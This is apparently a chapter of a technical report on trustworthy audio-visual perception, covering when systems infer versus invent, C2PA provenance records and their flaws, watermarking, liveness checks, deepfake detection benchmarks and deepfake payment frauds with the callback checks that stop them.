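Video with sound gives a model two signals that may conflict. *AVTrustBench* (Chowdhury, Nag and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models that accept both, using 600,000 samples across nine tasks. The tasks cover adversarial attacks, reasoning about how the parts of a scene fit together, and dependence on one of the two inputs. Most models fell well short of human-like comprehension.

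Chowdhury and colleagues also proposed CAVPref, a training method based on preference optimisation, which generally teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. CAVPref improved results by up to 30.19%, but the gain may be smaller on some tasks or with some models.

A buyer cannot tell from an overall score whether a model follows the image or the sound when the two conflict. Suppose a video shows a parked ambulance with its lights off while a siren sounds. A model may report that the ambulance's siren is on, although the sound could come from a vehicle out of view. A faithful report would mention the siren and the parked ambulance without connecting them. Testers can check for this error by swapping soundtracks between videos, which should change only the statements about sound.

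### Inference and invention

Perception systems can't avoid inference altogether, and users often want it. If a pedestrian stands behind a parked car with only head and shoulders showing, the detector should report a whole person. The image strongly supports that report, because those pixels would hardly ever occur without a person there. But the detector has to infer the position of the feet from knowledge about human bodies, and may get it wrong if the person is sitting in a wheelchair or standing on a step.

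When an object is partly hidden, the detector can give two outlines, one for the visible part and one for the estimated whole. CityPersons, a collection of street images, already labels pedestrians both ways. If only a ball rolls out from behind another car, the system would be inventing a child if it reported one. It can report the ball, and the planning software can slow its own vehicle because children often follow balls.

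A transcriber should not always correct a slip of the tongue. Suppose a doctor who is treating a patient's right knee says "left knee", and the transcriber writes "right knee" because the rest of the conversation is about the right one. The correction probably matches what she meant but not what she said, and it removes the contradiction that might have prompted someone to check. A medical or court record should keep the spoken word and put any suggested correction beside it. A speech therapist needs the slips as evidence, while someone reading live captions may prefer them corrected. The requirement therefore has to state which kind of transcript the user needs.

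Enhancing a dark photograph can involve simple arithmetic or inference. If two neighbouring areas have brightness levels of 2 and 4, multiplying by 20 gives 40 and 80, which makes the recorded difference visible, along with any noise. A generative model may also add details that such photographs usually contain. If the letter B and the figure 8 on a number plate would have produced the same dark pixels, the model's choice between them is a guess based on typical photographs. Darkening the enhanced picture and comparing it with the original would not expose the guess, because either character would match. A wrong guess hardly matters in a holiday photograph, but it could lead police to stop the wrong car.

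Inference is most useful when a gap would do more harm than an occasional wrong guess, as when a pedestrian is half hidden from a car's camera. If a reader might mistake a guess for an observation, the report should label the guess as one. For example, a medical transcript could include "inaudible, possibly amoxicillin" and link to the recording so that the doctor can listen again.

To place such marks, the system must identify which words depend on the sound. *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions* (2026) addresses this problem for short spans of words. One simple intervention is to silence the sound under a word and transcribe the recording again. If the word disappears, it depended on the sound, but if it stays, context alone was enough to produce it, and the doctor may want to check it against the recording. The software that stores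 the transcript must also preserve the mark, or the next doctor will mistake a guess for something the patient was told.

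## Authenticity and proof of where a recording came from

Transcription software can mark every guess it makes and still mislead a doctor if someone edited the recording beforehand. A recording's authenticity can mean that nobody has altered the file since capture, that it came from the named device or person, or that it records a real scene. A file can meet one of these conditions but not another.

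| Case | Unaltered since capture | From the named device or person | Records a real scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed photograph of a screen showing a fake | Yes | Yes | No, only a real screen |
| Account holder's recorded voice, replayed to her bank | Yes | The voice is hers, but the call is not | Yes, but an earlier one |
| Staged event taken with a press camera | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not the event in the caption |
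| Phone picture changed by the phone's own software | Depends on when capture ends | Yes | Partly |

It is easy to photograph a deepfake on a screen with a camera app that attaches signed records, and *Solutions to Deepfakes* (2024) includes such a picture. A camera that also measures distance could catch some of these pictures. Conference Intel's *Scoop* summarises a proposal to compare the measured depth with the depth the picture suggests, since a screen is flat even when it shows a street scene. No sensor can detect that an event was staged, because the people in it really were in front of the camera.

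Phone pictures are hard to classify as authentic or altered because phones routinely merge several exposures and remove noise. If the software also replaces closed eyes with open ones from a frame taken half a second earlier, the picture combines real parts of a face that the camera never captured together. Paquin (2025) argues in *Where are you from* that "AI or not" matters less than where a file came from, who made it and how they changed it. A requirement should therefore list the processing it allows between sensor and file. An insurer might accept brightness correction in photographs of a damaged car but not software that fills in missing detail.

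### How a provenance record works

A provenance record is attached to a media file and gives signed information about how, when and with what tools the file was made and edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which has more than 300 members and calls its records Content Credentials. C2PA (2025) and C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification describe how the standard works. For example, if a newspaper photographer takes a picture with a camera that follows the standard, the camera can attach a signed record of how and when the picture was taken.

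1. The camera computes a hash of the picture, a number of fixed length calculated from the file's bytes. Changing one pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.
2. The camera writes a list of statements, which C2PA calls assertions. Two are compulsory: what someone did to the file (for example, "created") and the hash that ties the record to it. Others may give the camera model or the time.
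3. The camera gathers these into a claim and signs it with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera.
4. It adds a certificate, in which a certification authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to this kind of product. A chain of such certificates leads back to an authority on C2PA's trust list.
5. When the picture editor crops the photograph, the editing program makes a new record with a new hash, describes the crop, and refers to the camera's record as an "ingredient".
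6. A reader's software checks the signature, the certificates and the hash.

In simplified form, the camera computes

*h* = Hash(covered bytes), *s* = Sign(private key, claim containing *h*)

and the reader's software accepts the file only if

Verify(public key, claim, *s*) succeeds and Hash(covered bytes received) = *h*

The reader never needs the private key, so anyone can check a record without being able to make one.

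### What a valid signature proves

If the check succeeds, someone or something with access to the private key signed these statements, an authority on the trust list vouched for that key, and the covered bytes have not changed since. The result is reliable only if the key stayed secret and the device worked properly. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) likewise states that a valid signature attributes statements to a key but does not certify that they are true.

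C2PA acknowledges that its records don't establish what is true. But its specification defines authenticity as a set of facts that software can verify as free from tampering. This definition doesn't cover whether the scene was real, though a reader who sees the word on a label may assume it does.

The signature does not normally identify the photographer either. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, the core standard does not attribute content to individuals or organisations, to protect privacy. An extension described in the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* lets a named person add a separate signature.

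A signature protects only the bytes it covers. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) examined the standard and several checking tools in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves a picture's location outside the covered bytes so that people can remove it later for privacy. When the researchers changed the location, a checking tool displayed the false one without a warning. They also found that an attacker can replace the trusted time stamp unnoticed, because nothing in the signed data refers to it.

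A provenance record can also fail verification after its certificate expires. An unchanged picture from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. C2PA's remedy works only if someone remembers to add a trusted time stamp before the certificate expires.

A missing provenance record is very weak evidence of forgery where few genuine photographs carry one. Suppose 2% of genuine photographs online have a valid record and no forged ones do. A missing record then multiplies the odds of forgery by 1/0.98, or about 1.02. If a newspaper's cameras attach a valid record to 98% of its photographs, a missing record on a supposed staff picture multiplies the odds by 1/0.02, or 50. The newspaper has good reason to question that picture, but a social network would be wrong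 to treat every picture without a record as suspect.

### The withdrawn Nikon certificates

Nikon introduced its Authenticity Service on 27 August 2025 in new software for its Z6III camera, mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness. Eight days later it confirmed "a technical issue" with the function that records provenance. It suspended the service, and PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) quotes the public notice of 5 September.

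Nikon then emailed registered users that it would invalidate all certificates issued between the launch and the suspension. It wrote that the credentials on the affected pictures "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". The full email appears in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*.

The email doesn't describe the flaw. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the photographer Adam Horshack had found he could make the camera sign pictures it had not taken, including an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner.

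According to C2PA's FAQ, faking its records is infeasible because it would require breaking current cryptographic standards. But Horshack got a trusted camera to sign a false statement without breaking any of them.

Revoking the certificates only partly solved the problem. A camera kept its certificate until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service, so an owner who stayed offline could keep signing images. Verification tools could check whether a certificate was still valid, but didn't do so by default. In April 2026 Golaszewski and colleagues reported that Adobe's tool still accepted a signed AI image from a Z6III whose certificate Nikon had revoked, while another tool rejected it, and that neither tool reported the revocation.

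C2PA made checking whether a certificate has been withdrawn optional because of privacy. The permitted method is to contact the certificate's issuer online, which can reveal that somebody is looking at a particular file. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloadable lists of withdrawn certificates would protect privacy better, but the standard forbids them. Some of their other suggestions went into version 2.3 of the standard, in January 2026, and into the Pixel 10 Pro. The researchers found that version 2.4, in April, addressed none of their concerns.

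A buyer can still require a checking tool that rejects withdrawn certificates. The buyer should also ask what happens to genuine pictures signed with those certificates, because when Nikon withdrew its certificates, it cancelled the proof on every picture its customers had signed during that period.

### Marks hidden in the picture or sound

A provenance record is stored alongside the content in a file, so a screenshot does not include it. A watermark is a change to the pixels or sound itself that is too slight for people to notice but that software can detect. *A Survey of Defenses against AI-generated Visual Media* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes watermarks that developers add before, during or after generation. A decoder later extracts the mark and compares it with the original.

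In a simple watermark, a secret key determines a pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each of 250,000 pixels. The generator adds the pattern to the picture, changing each pixel by one brightness level. To detect the watermark, a program multiplies each pixel's difference from its surroundings by the pattern's value at that point and adds the results. If these differences are typically about 20 levels, an unmarked picture gives a total near zero, with a standard deviation of 20 × √250,000 = 10,000. The watermark adds 250,000 to the total, or 25 standard deviations, so the program is almost certain to detect it.

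Editing weakens the mark. Suppose that compression and resizing leave a tenth of it, so that the average score falls to 2.5 standard deviations. The operator now has to choose a threshold:

| Threshold, in standard deviations | False alarms per million unmarked pictures | Share of weakened marks found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 23,000 | 69% |
| 3 | About 1,350 | 31% |
| 5 | About 0.3 | 0.6% |

A service that checks billions of pictures needs a very low rate of false alarms, so it will miss the watermark in many heavily edited pictures. A stronger watermark would help, but people might see or hear it.

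To mark images, Google DeepMind's SynthID family of watermarks uses neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. One network adds the mark and another learns to find it, even after common edits such as cropping and compression. In *SynthID-Image* (2025), Gowal, Bunel and colleagues at Google reported that the company had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. The audio version converts sound into a picture of its frequencies over time, adds the mark there and converts the result back to sound.

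A deliberate attack can damage watermarks more than ordinary editing does. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added noise to watermarked images and used a generative model to reconstruct them. This removed 93% to 99% of the watermarks made by one of the more robust methods, while the older attacks they tested removed at most 3%. They studied openly available watermarks, so the figures don't necessarily apply to SynthID.

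Forging a watermark may be worse, because it makes a genuine picture look artificial. In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2025), Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues copied one type of watermark onto other pictures using a single marked example and an unrelated model. A politician could use such a forgery to dismiss a real photograph. Microsoft's report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) describes "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. It also warns against opening a watermark detector to the public without safeguards, because an attacker can query it repeatedly until an altered file gives the desired result.

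Young and colleagues recommend combining the two methods, with a watermark carrying an identifier that leads to a signed record stored elsewhere. If someone strips the record from the file, a checking tool can still fetch the stored copy. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so it has an interest in this solution, but the report describes the limits openly. The record and the watermark can also contradict each other, for example if a valid record describes the image as an ordinary photograph but the pixels carry a generator's watermark. A checking tool should then report the conflict instead of showing only the first result it finds.

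### Checking that a face or voice is live

Provenance records and watermarks provide information about files. A bank checking a caller's identity has to know whether the person is present during the call, and a genuine recording made earlier cannot establish that.

In a presentation attack, an impostor puts something in front of the sensor, such as a printed photograph, a silicone mask or a loudspeaker. Liveness tests check for signs of a real person. A face check may measure depth, detect the texture of paper or a screen, or require the user to turn their head. Some phones flash a random sequence of colours and check that the face reflects it. A voice check can require the caller to say random digits, which stops an old recording but not a program that imitates the impersonated person's voice in real time.

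In an injection attack, the impostor bypasses the sensor and feeds a prepared stream to the software. The stream can show a deepfake that turns its head on request, and the software has no paper or screen to detect. Defences therefore have to establish where the stream came from. The app can look for software that imitates a camera, and the phone's hardware can sign frames as they leave the sensor. *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes encrypting and authenticating the data all the way from the sensor to the C2PA record. This would not stop someone from holding a mask in front of the lens, so an identity check also needs defences against fakes shown to the camera.

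ISO/IEC 30107 is the international standard for presentation attacks, and its third part covers testing. It uses two main error rates:

attack error rate = attacks of one kind accepted as genuine ÷ all attacks of that kind

genuine-user error rate = genuine attempts rejected as attacks ÷ all genuine attempts

The standard calls these APCER and BPCER. It requires testers to calculate the attack error rate separately for each kind of attack. Suppose a check accepts 0 of 100 printed photographs, 2 of 100 replayed videos and 30 of 100 masks. The average is about 11%, but an impostor who knows that masks work best will wear one and pass the check 30% of the time. The impostor must also resemble the account holder, so the standard has another measure for how often an attack gets through the whole system. The standard sets no maximum for any of these rates.

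Independent tests suggest caution about claims of general protection. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, published in 2023 by Ngan, Grother and Hom of the US standards institute NIST, tested 82 programs against nine kinds of presentation attack. Some programs detected two or three kinds well, but none detected all nine. The programs used only ordinary images, so the results do not cover phones with depth sensors or coloured flashes. Newer programs may also do better.

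Replayed voices were harder to detect in *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a public competition. When set so that both error rates were equal, the best entry accepted about 24% of replays and rejected about 24% of genuine speakers. The teams had trained their systems mostly on simulated rooms, but the test used real ones. A bank would also have to expect this kind of distribution shift.

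ISO/IEC 30107 does not cover injection. A European technical specification, CEN/TS 18099 (2024), describes how to test for it, but there seem to be few independent public results so far. On an ordinary telephone call, the bank doesn't control the microphone, and a recording fed into the line may sound much like one played through a loudspeaker. The earlier requirement for the bank's voice check excluded copies of the account holder's voice.

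To cover replayed and synthetic speech, the bank could keep the same limits but give the independent team ten minutes of the account holder's recorded speech. The team could send replayed or synthetic speech through a loudspeaker or directly into the line, and the check would pass only if each method gave access to no more than 1 account in 1,000. A check with error rates near those in the competition would fail. The bank could instead treat the voice as one piece of evidence and call the customer back on her registered number before it moves any money.

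### What labelling laws require

Several laws now require companies to label AI-generated media.

| Law | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of generators mark output in machine-readable form; professional users disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text | 2 August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Generators with over a million monthly users embed hidden disclosures and offer a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
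| California, later duties | Large platforms show provenance data; makers of cameras, phones and recorders offer signed records | 1 January 2027 and 1 January 2028 |
| China's labelling measures | Generators add visible or audible labels and hidden ones in the file data; platforms check for them | 1 September 2025 |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires the marking of AI-generated content to be effective, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but it doesn't name a method. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the input, which probably means that much of a phone's ordinary processing needs no mark. The Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the Act would give generators already on the market more time, so the marking duty may start later for them.

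The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version of a code that sets out practical steps for complying. The code is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026).

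California's disclosure rules for AI systems were due to start in January 2026, but a 2025 law postponed them. Hidden disclosures must identify the provider, the system and the time of creation. Platforms will later have their own duties, which include not knowingly removing provenance data that follows a recognised standard.

China's rules impose the most demanding requirements on platforms. A platform that finds a hidden label must tell users that the content is AI-generated. If there is no label but the uploader declares the content AI-generated, the platform must describe it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform detects only traces of generation, it must describe the content as suspected of being AI-generated. The rules also forbid people to maliciously delete, alter or forge labels.

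Except for California's duty on makers of recording devices, these laws mostly concern artificial content. They don't help a witness prove that a video is genuine. They also reach honest companies more easily than fraudsters, who can use a generator that adds no mark. Viewers who learn to expect labels on fakes may trust an unlabelled fake more.

### The case for provenance, and the objections

Provenance suits organizations that want to prove where a file came from, such as news agencies and insurers, because they can control their cameras, editing programs and checks. Better image generators can undermine classifiers that judge a file by its content, but they don't weaken a signature. The news agency AFP tested provenance during the 2024 US elections with a prototype Nikon camera, a stored original and an invisible watermark. Nikon Rumors' *AFP validates a certification test of its photos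 via the C2PA standard* (2025) reproduces the agency's claim that the combination can guarantee a photograph's authenticity throughout distribution. After the Z6III flaw, "guarantee" looks too strong, but a forger would still have had to defeat several safeguards instead of one.

Perception systems can benefit in the same way. If a factory's inspection software accepts only frames signed by its own cameras, an intruder on the network can't simply substitute another video.

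Critics point out that most people never see the records. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A lost record can be recovered through a watermark or a fingerprint, which is a number that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* presents the combination of record, watermark and fingerprint as the most complete solution. Fingerprints can match the wrong picture, and C2PA itself recommends that a person review such matches. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026) proposes keeping authentication records outside the file, in a database shared by several organisations. Recovery can work well when a platform removes the record through carelessness, but less well when someone deliberately removes the watermark too.

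Privacy is a more serious objection for a source who could go to prison. A time, a place and a camera's certificate may identify the person who filmed a police beating even if the record contains no name. C2PA replies that its records are optional and that people can remove sensitive details. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* says that companies may not follow this guidance. It also notes that C2PA's own study of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech.

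The Pixel's editable location shows how privacy and integrity can conflict. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest adding signatures that would let someone remove a detail but would make any replacement detectable. That would address forged locations, but an optional record protects a source only as long as editors and courts don't demand one.

The same pressure could exclude people who have no signing device. The World Privacy Forum warns that the absence of a record can count against a file. C2PA replies that anyone may use its standard without a licence fee. However, a device maker still has to pass an evaluation and pay for certificates before its products appear on the trusted list, and a free standard doesn't help someone whose old phone can't sign recordings.

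Young and colleagues advise public checking tools to show only high-confidence results by default. They also conclude that an ordinary offline camera can't provide such results without secure hardware. Together, these positions would favour people with new and expensive equipment, so they also ask the industry to find ways of displaying results that don't discredit genuine media that lack secure records. It would help if a tool that finds no record reported the origin as unknown. An editor should then check an unsigned video as editors did before signatures existed, by questioning the witness and comparing the footage with the place.

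## Detection of forged images, video and speech

When a file has no signature or watermark, an editor can still look for signs of forgery in the picture or sound itself. A detector is a program that does this automatically and gives each file a score, which here is higher for files that seem forged. It needs no help from whoever made the file, but it works only if forgeries differ from genuine recordings in a way it can measure, and those differences tend to shrink.

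### Signs of forgery and why they fade

Many image generators build a picture on a small grid and enlarge it in steps. This makes neighbouring pixels depend on each other in a regular way, which can leave faint peaks in the picture's frequency spectrum (its breakdown into coarse and fine patterns). Speech synthesisers also leave traces, often from the vocoder, the component that produces the final sound wave. Lisena, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Future-Proofing Deepfake Detection by Integrating Audio, Video, and Text*, point out that many synthesisers share similar vocoders, so a detector can sometimes recognise speech from a synthesiser it was not trained on.

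A generator with a new design leaves different traces, and compression can destroy existing traces because JPEG and MP3 discard fine detail to save space. For *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 232 images and 173 videos from political incidents on social media. The spectra of the forged images differed substantially from those of laboratory forgeries. They suggest this was partly because platforms had compressed and re-encoded the images.

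Forged images and video can also contain physical or anatomical errors, such as inconsistent shadows from a single lamp, hands with the wrong number of fingers, or skin that lacks the slight colour change of each heartbeat. Better generators make fewer of these errors, and a face swap may make none, since it can keep the shadows, and perhaps even the pulse, from the original footage. The colour change from a pulse is so small that video compression can erase it.

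A detector can also compare the lips with the voice. The lips should close for "b", "m" and "p", and a forger who replaces only the sound may get the timing wrong. Lisena and colleagues note that this check has become less effective because recent forgeries synchronise lips and voice so well. It can also wrongly flag genuine footage, such as an interview dubbed into another language.

Developers can avoid adapting a detector to each new generator by training it only on genuine recordings and flagging whatever differs greatly from them. But genuine recordings vary widely. Lin and colleagues found that even genuine pictures from social media differed substantially from those in laboratory collections, so such a detector might flag a genuine picture because a platform had compressed it heavily.

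Most detectors are neural networks that learn any difference between the forged and genuine files in their training data, including irrelevant ones. If all the forged clips have a lower resolution than the genuine ones, the network may learn to detect low resolution. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the apparent progress on benchmarks to networks learning such irrelevant differences.

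### Error measures and rare forgeries

Researchers commonly report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of forgeries a detector catches against the share of genuine files it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen forgery scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine file. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score genuine files higher than forged ones.

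Speech forgery detectors are usually evaluated by their equal error rate (EER). Testers adjust the detector's threshold until the share of forgeries it misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags, and report that share.

Both measures ignore the threshold that a user would set. In ASVspoof 5, the successor to ASVspoof 2021, the best entry had an EER of 2.59% (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, *ASVspoof 5*, 2024). But it accepted every forgery at the threshold that the organisers had calculated from assumed costs and an assumed 5% share of forgeries. The rules encouraged teams to calibrate their scores as measures of evidence but did not require it, and this team had instead scaled its scores to lie between 0 and 1.

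As with the gun alerts in schools, most alarms can be false when forgeries are rare. Let *f* be the share of files that are forged, *d* the share of forgeries the detector catches and *a* the share of genuine files it flags. Then:

share of flagged files that are forged = *f* × *d* ÷ (*f* × *d* + (1 − *f*) × *a*)

If 1 file in 1,000 is forged and a detector correctly classifies 95% of both forged and genuine files, only about 1.9% of the files it flags are forged. Among a million files, it catches 950 of the 1,000 forgeries but also flags 49,950 genuine files. If 5% of the files were forged, as the ASVspoof organisers assumed, half of the flagged files would be forged. For 90% of flagged files to be forged when the rate is 1 in 1,000, a detector that still catches 95% of forgeries could flag only about 1 genuine file in 9,500.

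### Tests on material from real use

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on files that people flagged in 2024 as possibly manipulated, either on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. The collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The table compares three openly available detectors for each medium on their original tests and on these files. The last column gives the accuracy of the best commercial detector.

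| Medium | AUC on original tests | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best commercial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 78% |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 89% |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 82% |

People mostly submitted files they were unsure about, so the collection is probably harder than a random sample from the internet. The audio result for commercial detectors is likely too high, because when the researchers could not trace a recording, they labelled it forged only if it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it.

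Further training on part of the collection greatly improved the video and audio detectors, which suggests that outdated training data caused much of the failure. But background music, which forgers often add, still lowered the accuracy of the retrained audio detectors by about 18%.

Results on later material were similar. On the political files that Lin and colleagues collected, no detector from a university or government programme exceeded an AUC of 0.75. Paid detectors generally did better than free ones. In a benchmark cited in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), simple changes in quality defeated most openly available detectors, so a forger may not need any skill to evade them.

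In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent generators to make 2,420 five-second clips of people speaking in public, and added 271 genuine clips. They tested nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a collection of manipulated faces from 2019. The detectors had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.94 on another collection of face forgeries but only 0.44 to 0.70 on the new clips.

The researchers then retrained the best detector on clips from a single new generator, HunyuanVideo. Its AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on clips from xAI's Grok Imagine, which it had not seen in training, but stayed at about 0.70 on clips from Kling. Training on LTX instead lowered the average AUC. Newer training data can therefore help a lot, but developers can't easily predict which generators it will help with.

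*TwinD* (2026) reports a detector that generalises much better. Its AUC averaged 0.956 on generators absent from its training, including those in DF26, and was at least 0.888 on each. The best earlier detector averaged about 0.21 lower. These are the developers' own figures, so they need independent confirmation, but they are strong evidence that current video generators still leave shared traces. Tests of still images have also become broader. The 2026 NTIRE competition combined 42 generators with 36 kinds of alteration, according to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026).

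### Tests on synthetic speech

ASVspoof 5 uses genuine speech from audiobook recordings by thousands of volunteers. Contributors built voice-cloning systems and tuned them against stand-in detectors, so the forgeries were harder to catch than ordinary synthetic speech. The test set contained 16 kinds of attack that did not appear in the training data, and most conditions involved compression. Two detectors that had done well in earlier competitions had EERs of 29% and 36%. The best team restricted to the official training data reached 8.6%, and the best team allowed to use other data and pre-trained models reached the 2.59% mentioned above.

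Commercial detectors have since had far lower reported error rates on the same test. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper about a rival product, cites leaderboard results of 0.38% to 0.79% for four of them. By then, the developers had had time to study the attacks used in the competition. If 1 recording in 1,000 is forged, a detector with a 0.38% error rate on both real and forged recordings raises about four false alarms for every forgery it catches.

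*Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) introduced a leaderboard for detectors of forged speech. It compared detectors on 14 test sets and found that many had high error rates on material unlike their training data. The leading systems have improved since. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) lists pooled equal error rates of 1.6% to 2.3% for the top three and claims 1.5% for its own detector.

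Developers can tune their detectors to published test sets. Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues prevented this in *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (2025) by keeping all the recordings secret and running the entrants' programs themselves. The recordings came from 21 genuine sources, including telephone calls and old radio programmes, and from 13 speech generators. The table shows the best team's results.

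| Synthetic speech | Forgeries caught | Genuine recordings wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79% | 5% |
| Compressed, resampled or similarly processed | 67% | 7% |
| Disguised | 39% | 8% |

The organisers disguised the forged speech in simple ways. They added car noise or echo, played the speech through a loudspeaker and recorded it again, or did all of these. They didn't alter the genuine recordings, so the test didn't measure how many genuine recordings with car noise the detectors would have flagged as forged.

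Better training data also improves the detection of forged speech. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025), it raised the share of forgeries detected from 76% to 92% for speech generated by MiniMax, a commercial voice service. That test used only synthetic speech, so a buyer would also need to know how often the detector flags genuine speech as forged.

### People and machines on the same clips

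Shykula and colleagues also showed their clips, without sound, to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers recognised 52.6% of the forged clips and 76.0% of the genuine ones. This is better than chance, although the researchers describe the first figure as near chance. The volunteers called 24% of the genuine clips forged, so if they had been unable to tell the difference, they would have caught only 24% of the forgeries.

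Averaged over both kinds, the volunteers were right about 64% of the time. The best of the nine detectors had an equal error rate of 35.9%, so it was also right about 64% of the time.

However, people and detectors failed on different clips. When LTX animated the first frame of a genuine video, people caught only 25.2% of the results, about the same as their false-alarm rate on genuine clips. Three of the nine detectors had AUCs of about 0.80 to 0.84 on those clips, so they were using traces that people could not see. People caught 76.5% of Grok Imagine's clips, but eight of the nine detectors scored them as less suspicious than genuine ones. A newsroom that uses both a person and a detector may therefore catch more forgeries than with either alone, but it will also get more false alarms.

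Specialists with more time can do much better. Chandra and colleagues estimate that forensic analysts are at least 90% accurate, because two trained labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of files. Agreement does not prove accuracy, and the analysts had set aside files they couldn't classify. Unlike the detectors, they could also search the web for the original recording and check who had published it.

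### Two frauds and the checks that stop them

In early 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, joined a video call with forgeries of the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee then transferred more than $25 million to the fraudsters, as Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026) recounts without naming the company.

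The employee could have stopped the fraud by hanging up and calling the financial officer on a number from the company's directory. Interpol now recommends this check in a public campaign, according to Cyprus Mail's *Police warn of AI deepfake scams as relatives, friends impersonated* (2026). The check works however good the forgery is, because the fraudster does not control the officer's telephone.

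In a US indictment unsealed on 5 November 2026, prosecutors allege a larger scheme in which three men and their accomplices stole about $129 million from businesses between July 2024 and February 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud*, an employee who could approve large payments received a message, apparently from the chief executive, about a confidential acquisition, with a non-disclosure agreement to sign. A call followed in which AI imitated the executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake executive then referred the employee to another member of the group, who impersonated a lawyer at an international firm.

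The employee had reached the lawyer through the fraudsters, so the lawyer's confirmation only appeared independent. The non-disclosure agreement also discouraged the employee from asking a colleague. Both tricks would have failed if the company had required staff to confirm payments through contact details it already held, regardless of any agreement they had signed.

One attempt failed at a New York investment bank when the back office stopped a transfer of about $2.85 million that an employee had authorised. Separate approval forces a fraudster to deceive people who were not on the call.

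### Must detection fail in the end?

There is a simple argument that detectors will eventually become useless. Generators learn to imitate genuine recordings. If they ever produced each possible file exactly as often as genuine recording does, a file would contain no information about its origin, and no detector could do better than guessing.

The argument also applies before the imitation is perfect. Let *D* be the largest difference between the probabilities that a forgery and a genuine recording fall into any one set of files. Statisticians call this the total variation distance. The files that a detector flags are one such set, so for every detector:

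share of forgeries flagged − share of genuine files flagged ≤ *D*

If *D* is 0.1, a detector that flags 5% of genuine files can catch at most 15% of forgeries, however much computing power it has.

The mathematics is sound, but it does not establish that *D* will approach zero. Developers mostly need their generators to satisfy people, and the LTX clips show that a video can satisfy people and still carry traces that software detects. Matching every statistical detail of camera noise would take effort that few customers would pay for. But fraudsters don't need *D* to be small on average, because they can make many forgeries, test them on a detector and send the one that passes. Genuine recordings are also becoming more like synthetic ones as phones use more generative processing.

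A checker can compensate for a weak detector by examining many files. If a detector is right 60% of the time on each of 101 independent clips from the same account, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. This could expose an account that publishes forgeries every day. It helps much less with a single phone call, because the detector tends to repeat its errors from one segment to the next, as it does on neighbouring video frames.

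A checker can also compare the file with recordings of the person it supposedly shows. A clone may resemble human speech in general without matching how this financial officer pauses, moves her head or chooses words. Lisena and colleagues argue that imitating a person's face, voice and language consistently is much harder than imitating any one of them. In the inequality, adding sound to a picture can't reduce *D*, though a real detector may use the combination badly. A fraudster with hours of interviews to train on can narrow these differences too, so this comparison delays the problem but doesn't refute the argument.

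Context is a stronger reply because it lies outside the file. If a video shows a minister speaking in Paris, an editor can find out whether she was there and whether anyone else filmed her. The inequality applies only to what a detector can infer from the file, so even a perfect forgery wouldn't change this evidence. The inequality doesn't apply to provenance records or callbacks either, for the same reason. Detection from content alone may remain useful for years, but organisations shouldn't make it their only permanent safeguard.

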